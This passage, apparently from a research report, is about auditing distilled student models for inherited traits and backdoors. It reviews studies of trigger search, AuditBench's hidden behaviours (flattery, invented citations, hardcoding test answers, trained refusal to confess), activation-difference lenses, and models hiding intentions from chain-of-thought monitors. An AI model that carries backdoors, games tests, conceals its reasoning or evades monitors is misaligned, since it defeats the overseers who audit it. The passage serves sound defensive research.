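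Steerling-8B's concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because training computation differed, the gap doesn't show how much interpretability itself reduced performance. In more controlled experiments, over a thousandfold range of computation, interpretability reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

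The models from larger training runs were also more interpretable, in that they predicted concepts more accurately and more of their output came from the named concepts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller models were easier to understand. But these measures reflect how well a model uses the concepts it was trained on, not how easily people could find an unexpected disposition in it.

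Steerling-8B was not distilled from a teacher, but a developer could in principle use such a model as a student. The main obstacle to auditing that student would be the part of each score that comes from outside the named concepts. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the word "Sure" has a score of 3, of which 1 comes from named concepts and 2 from the rest. The sum is exact, but two thirds of the score is unexplained. An inherited disposition that nobody had labeled could be in that part, or spread across several harmless-looking concepts. An auditor could at least start with prompts where the unexplained share is unusually large.

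## Whether testing a student reveals what it inherited

Developers mostly judge a model by its answers, and a small student takes less computation to test than its teacher. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 1,000 tests of a 70B teacher take as much computation as about 23,000 tests of a 3B student. The extra tests help to find rare misbehaviour scattered across ordinary inputs, but they help much less with finding a backdoor.

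### What the extra tests can rule out

If a student misbehaves with probability p on each of n independent tests, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this probability at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A student that passes 1,000 tests could still misbehave on up to about 0.3% of similar inputs, and one that passes 23,000 could still misbehave on up to about 0.013%. If a student misbehaves on one in 5,000 prompts, 1,000 tests would miss the problem 82% of the time, and 23,000 tests would miss it 1% of the time.

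In practice the saving is often smaller, because most audits also pay for a language model to judge the answers. If the judge costs as much to run as the 70B teacher, the same budget covers only 1.9 times as many tests of the 3B student as of the teacher, instead of 23 times as many. An unreliable judge also weakens the result. If it recognises only half of the bad answers, the upper bound doubles.

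The bound also covers only the kind of input tested. If a backdoor's trigger is a combination of three words from a list of 10,000, there are about 167 billion possible triggers, whatever the size of the model. With one combination per prompt, 23,000 prompts have about a one in 7 million chance of including the trigger. An auditor could test 161,700 combinations at once by putting 100 words in each prompt, but 23,000 prompts would still cover only about 2% of the total. Many models would also respond strangely to a jumble of 100 words without having a backdoor.

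An auditor who can read the student's probabilities can do better by testing the 10,000 words one at a time. In the earlier example of a backdoor that made a model answer in French, one of the three trigger words raised the probability of French from 0.002% to 0.09%. The auditor would see such a jump directly, whereas an auditor who saw only sampled answers would need about 1,100 answers per word to expect a single one in French. But this method works only if the auditor already suspects French and each trigger word has some effect by itself.

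### Questioning students with a planted sentiment

Draganov and colleagues audited four students that had acquired a bias in favor of Ronald Reagan from the filtered answers of a Gemma 3 12B teacher. Only the Gemma 3 12B student started from the same weights as the teacher, and none of the four is known to be smaller than the teacher.

They used three kinds of audit:

- Petri, an automated tool, has one language model interrogate the student over several turns and another rate the conversation from 0 to 10.
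- Direct questioning asks the student four things, such as what its favourite thing is and where its loyalty lies.
- Prefilling makes the student begin its answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and lets it continue. This was possible only with the open models.

For the last two, GPT-5 judged whether something seemed off about the model.

The researchers repeated the audits on students with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when a prompt evoked Reagan. To plant it, they told the teacher to think of Reagan while rewording ordinary prompts and of Catholicism while answering them. They removed visible references to both subjects and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The table shows Petri's average rating for "needs attention" and how often GPT-5 expressed suspicion.

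| Model | Petri: sentiment | Petri: backdoor | Questions: sentiment | Questions: backdoor | Prefilling: sentiment | Prefilling: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 100% | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 7.8 | 100% | 10% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.8 | 6.8 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.8 | 7.4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

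Petri hardly separated most of the students from the clean model. Direct questions did much better with the plain sentiment, but GPT-5 could be suspicious of a model without identifying what was wrong with it. GPT-5 recognised that someone had steered the model's sentiment in at most 60% of these audits, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. It did neither for OLMo. The only clean model in the comparison was Gemma 3, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 would have been suspicious of a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo.

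The backdoored students were harder to catch because none of the four questions related to Reagan. Gemma 3 was an exception, but GPT-5 did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any of its explanations, so an auditor would not have known what to look for next. Instructing Petri to look for behaviour that depends on the prompt did not help either. It rated the evidence for a backdoor at 5.2 in GPT-4.1 and 5.0 in Gemma, compared with 4.8 in the clean model.

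This backdoor's trigger was less specific than a code word. Mentioning the United States also made the students favour Catholicism more often, though less than mentioning Reagan did. Asking for a favourite religion in a few hundred contexts would therefore have had a fair chance of exposing the backdoor, and running that many queries on a small student takes little compute. However, the auditor would still need to think of asking about religion.

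### How the student acquired the behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers used LoRA to train 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one behaviour. Half learned it from conversations generated by a Claude Sonnet model instructed to show it, which is sequence distillation from another model family. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents that described the behaviour. All 56 then received either milder or stronger training not to confess to it.

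An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe. Averaged over the tools available to it, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training not to confess.

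Part of this gap comes from how the models learned the behaviour. Among models with the milder training, agents that could inspect the internals succeeded in 47% of runs when the model had learned from documents, but about 34% when it had learned from conversations. A benchmark whose models all learned from documents would therefore make distilled behaviours look easier to find than they are. Traits learned from filtered answers might be even harder to find, because the conversations in *AuditBench* showed the behaviour openly.

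With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs overall. The best additional tool, which had a helper model write many text openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. But on the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One of the behaviours resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Agents rarely discovered this through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic, so agents found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training. This approach can reveal a trigger that no auditor would guess. It relies on the model having learned what its training prompts looked like, so it may fail for a student that acquired a backdoor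 through its teacher's probabilities without the whole trigger appearing in its training data.

*AuditBench* does not show whether smaller models are easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours in Qwen3 14B but did not audit those models, and no other benchmark seems to have compared sizes. The *AuditBench* results suggest that cheaper tests would not solve the main problem, which was thinking of the right hypothesis. In one case, a tool showed the agents that a model's activations concerned the format of programming problems. The model had been trained to cheat on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

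### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who can see a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning may be able to form a hypothesis about what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare the two using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 unrelated web texts through both versions of a model, subtract one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and average the differences for each of the first few tokens. They then translate these averages into related words and also use them as steering vectors while the model answers ordinary prompts.

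One of the researchers' test models was a Qwen2.5 7B student that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, with a teacher of the same size and starting weights. They recovered words from the student that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

The other models had learned false facts, harmful advice or a word they had to keep secret. The 33 models ranged from 1B to 32B parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had learned, and another model graded its description.

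| Information available to the agent | Identified the broad objective | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

There was little sign that small models were easier to read. In a statistical analysis of the grades, most of the models did not differ clearly, and only the 9B Gemma 2 seemed slightly harder to read. But the traits also varied from model to model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

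The method needs a reference model, which for a student should be the same model before distillation. The teacher usually cannot take its place, because a teacher with wider layers has activations of a different length, and even two models of equal width may represent the same concept along different directions. The reference does not have to match exactly, since Minder and colleagues got similar results for false facts when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model instead of the original chat model. But a student that started from random weights has no useful reference. If a pruned student already carried the trait before distillation, subtracting its earlier activations would remove the evidence.

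The traces also fade when the training data is more varied. With one unrelated text for every document about the false facts, the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Distillation on many kinds of questions is closer to chat training than to training on 40,000 documents about baking a cake, so the 91% success rate probably overstates how well the method would work on a typical student. Clean data can therefore help hide a trait from this method, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can also strengthen a backdoor.

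### Reading a student's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search it for signs of an unwanted disposition. The search is useful only if the answer depends on the reasoning and the reasoning is fairly honest. Small models' answers have depended less on their reasoning than larger models' answers have, at least on one kind of task.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters as they moved between boxes and write down the full arrangement after every swap. To test whether a model was using what it had written, Xin replaced one of the arrangements with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the solution followed from the mistake.

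The three Llama models in the test are especially relevant because the 3B and 1B versions were pruned and distilled from the 8B model. The 8B model followed the altered step 73% of the time, the 3B model 29% and the 1B model 7%. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% at 0.6B to 97–100% at 14B.

Most of this difference reflects ability, since a model that cannot track the boxes cannot carry a mistake forward correctly either. But when Xin counted only problems that the model had solved correctly up to the altered step, a gap remained, with 76% for the 8B Llama and 43% for the 3B one. The pattern may also be specific to tasks that models cannot do without writing out the steps. Without written steps, no capable model did clearly better than guessing once there were four or more swaps. On easier questions, a large model may be able to answer without them, and Xin cites work from 2023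 in which larger models often depended less on their reasoning.

A model's size seems to have little to do with how honest its reasoning is. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models, from 7B to 685B parameters, multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The models did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, and size explained only about 7% of the variation. Two models with 32B parameters acknowledged the hint 56.3% and 81.0% of the time.

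These rates depend heavily on the judge. A 27B Qwen model scored 68.3% with the main judge and 98.9% with another method. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which used models of 3B to 8B, also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Young found that models mentioned the hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers (roughly 88% versus 29% by a keyword count), so an auditor who reads only the answers will miss much of the evidence.

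Some evidence suggests that smaller models are easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. Larger models were somewhat better at it in two families of open models, but even the leading models succeeded at most 15.4% of the time, so being small makes a student only a little easier to monitor. On MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Xin cites, more capable models also tended to be harder to monitor.

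Other results vary by subject. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared checkpoints of a 1.5B student of DeepSeek's R1 and found that the more capable ones were easier to monitor in mathematics but often harder to monitor in other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, greater ability went with worse monitorability in mathematics but better in code.

A developer therefore cannot assume that a student's reasoning is informative just because the student is small or its teacher's reasoning was informative. Sequence distillation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's reasoning whether or not the student's own answers depend on it. Altering a step of the reasoning, as Xin did, is an easy way to check whether they do. Xin, Young and OpenAI did not test models with inherited traits, so their results do not establish that a student would mention an inherited preference.

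### When a clean result means little

A student may pass a test because the scenario is too hard for it, which is probably why a 3B Llama student did not blackmail anyone. If a student never blackmails anyone in 30 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its blackmail rate is 9.5%. But if half of its answers were gibberish, only 15 attempts count and the bound rises to 18%. An auditor can reduce this problem by checking whether the student understood the situation, or by testing the same disposition with a simpler question.

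The trait may also depend on a prompt that the auditor did not use. Nief and colleagues' students often lost their favourite animal when the system prompt changed. In *AuditBench*, every audited model received the system prompt that went with its hidden behaviour, which a real auditor might not have. This is a good reason to vary the system prompt across the extra tests that a small student allows. Running all 23,000 tests under one system prompt gives an upper bound of 0.013% for that prompt and none for any other. Dividing them evenly among ten prompts, which should include the one the finished product will use, gives a bound of about 0.13% for each.

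When a teacher is too expensive to test thoroughly, a clean student is some evidence that the teacher is clean too, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the student was to inherit the trait. If there is a 10% chance that a teacher has a backdoor, and a 90% chance that a student would inherit it, finding no backdoor in the student lowers the chance that the teacher has one to 1.1%. If the student had only a 10% chance of inheriting it, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Backdoors with rare triggers, such as De Muri and colleagues' code word, are closer to the second case. A clean teacher does not guarantee a clean student either. Chaudhari and colleagues' teachers seldom advertised on unfamiliar tasks, but their students often did.

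### Testing the teacher, the student and the starting model together

Testing the student alone can show that it has a trait, but not where the trait came from. Giving the same tests to the teacher and to the student's starting model narrows down the explanations:

| Starting model | Student | Teacher | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait rare | Trait common | Trait common | The student inherited the trait |
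| Trait common | Trait common | Either | The student already had the trait |
| Trait rare | Trait common | Trait rare | Distillation amplified a faint or dormant trait, or the training prompts caused it |
| Trait rare | Trait rare | Trait common | The trait did not pass, or the student cannot do the test |

If the starting model is a pruned version of the teacher, the second row is ambiguous, because the trait may have come from the teacher before distillation.

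The first row also needs a further check, because training can change a student's behaviour even when the teacher is clean, as it did in De Muri and colleagues' experiments. The best control is a student trained on the same prompts with a clean teacher. A developer without a clean teacher can use answers from an unrelated model, as Google DeepMind did with Olmo's data.

A student's low running cost helps most when comparing it with its starting model, because the two are equally cheap to test. Suppose a trait appears in 5% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's. With 1,000 tests of each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, and with 23,000 tests of each it is about 0.24. If the student is instead compared with a teacher that shows the trait in 10% of its answers, and the developer can afford only 1,000 tests of the teacher, running 23,000 tests of the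 student reduces the standard error only from 1.2 to 1.0.

An auditor with access to both models' token scores can also exaggerate the difference between the student and its starting model. Minder and colleagues cite earlier work that used this approach to bring out rare unwanted behaviours. If z₀ is the starting model's score for a token and z₁ is the student's, the auditor generates text from

z₀ + k(z₁ − z₀)

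where k is greater than 1. In the example of the French backdoor, suppose the starting model's log-odds of answering in French are −11 for every prompt. A prompt with one of the three trigger words raises the student's log-odds to −7, which still gives a probability of only 0.09%. With k = 3, the log-odds become −11 + 3 × 4 = 1, and the exaggerated model answers in French 73% of the time. The auditor would see the backdoor without finding the complete trigger, and without suspecting French in advance.

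Exaggeration also magnifies everything else the student learned, including its teacher's style and any new skills, and a large k can make the text incoherent. Using a student of a clean teacher as the reference would cancel out many of the harmless changes, but a developer who suspects the only available teacher has no such student.
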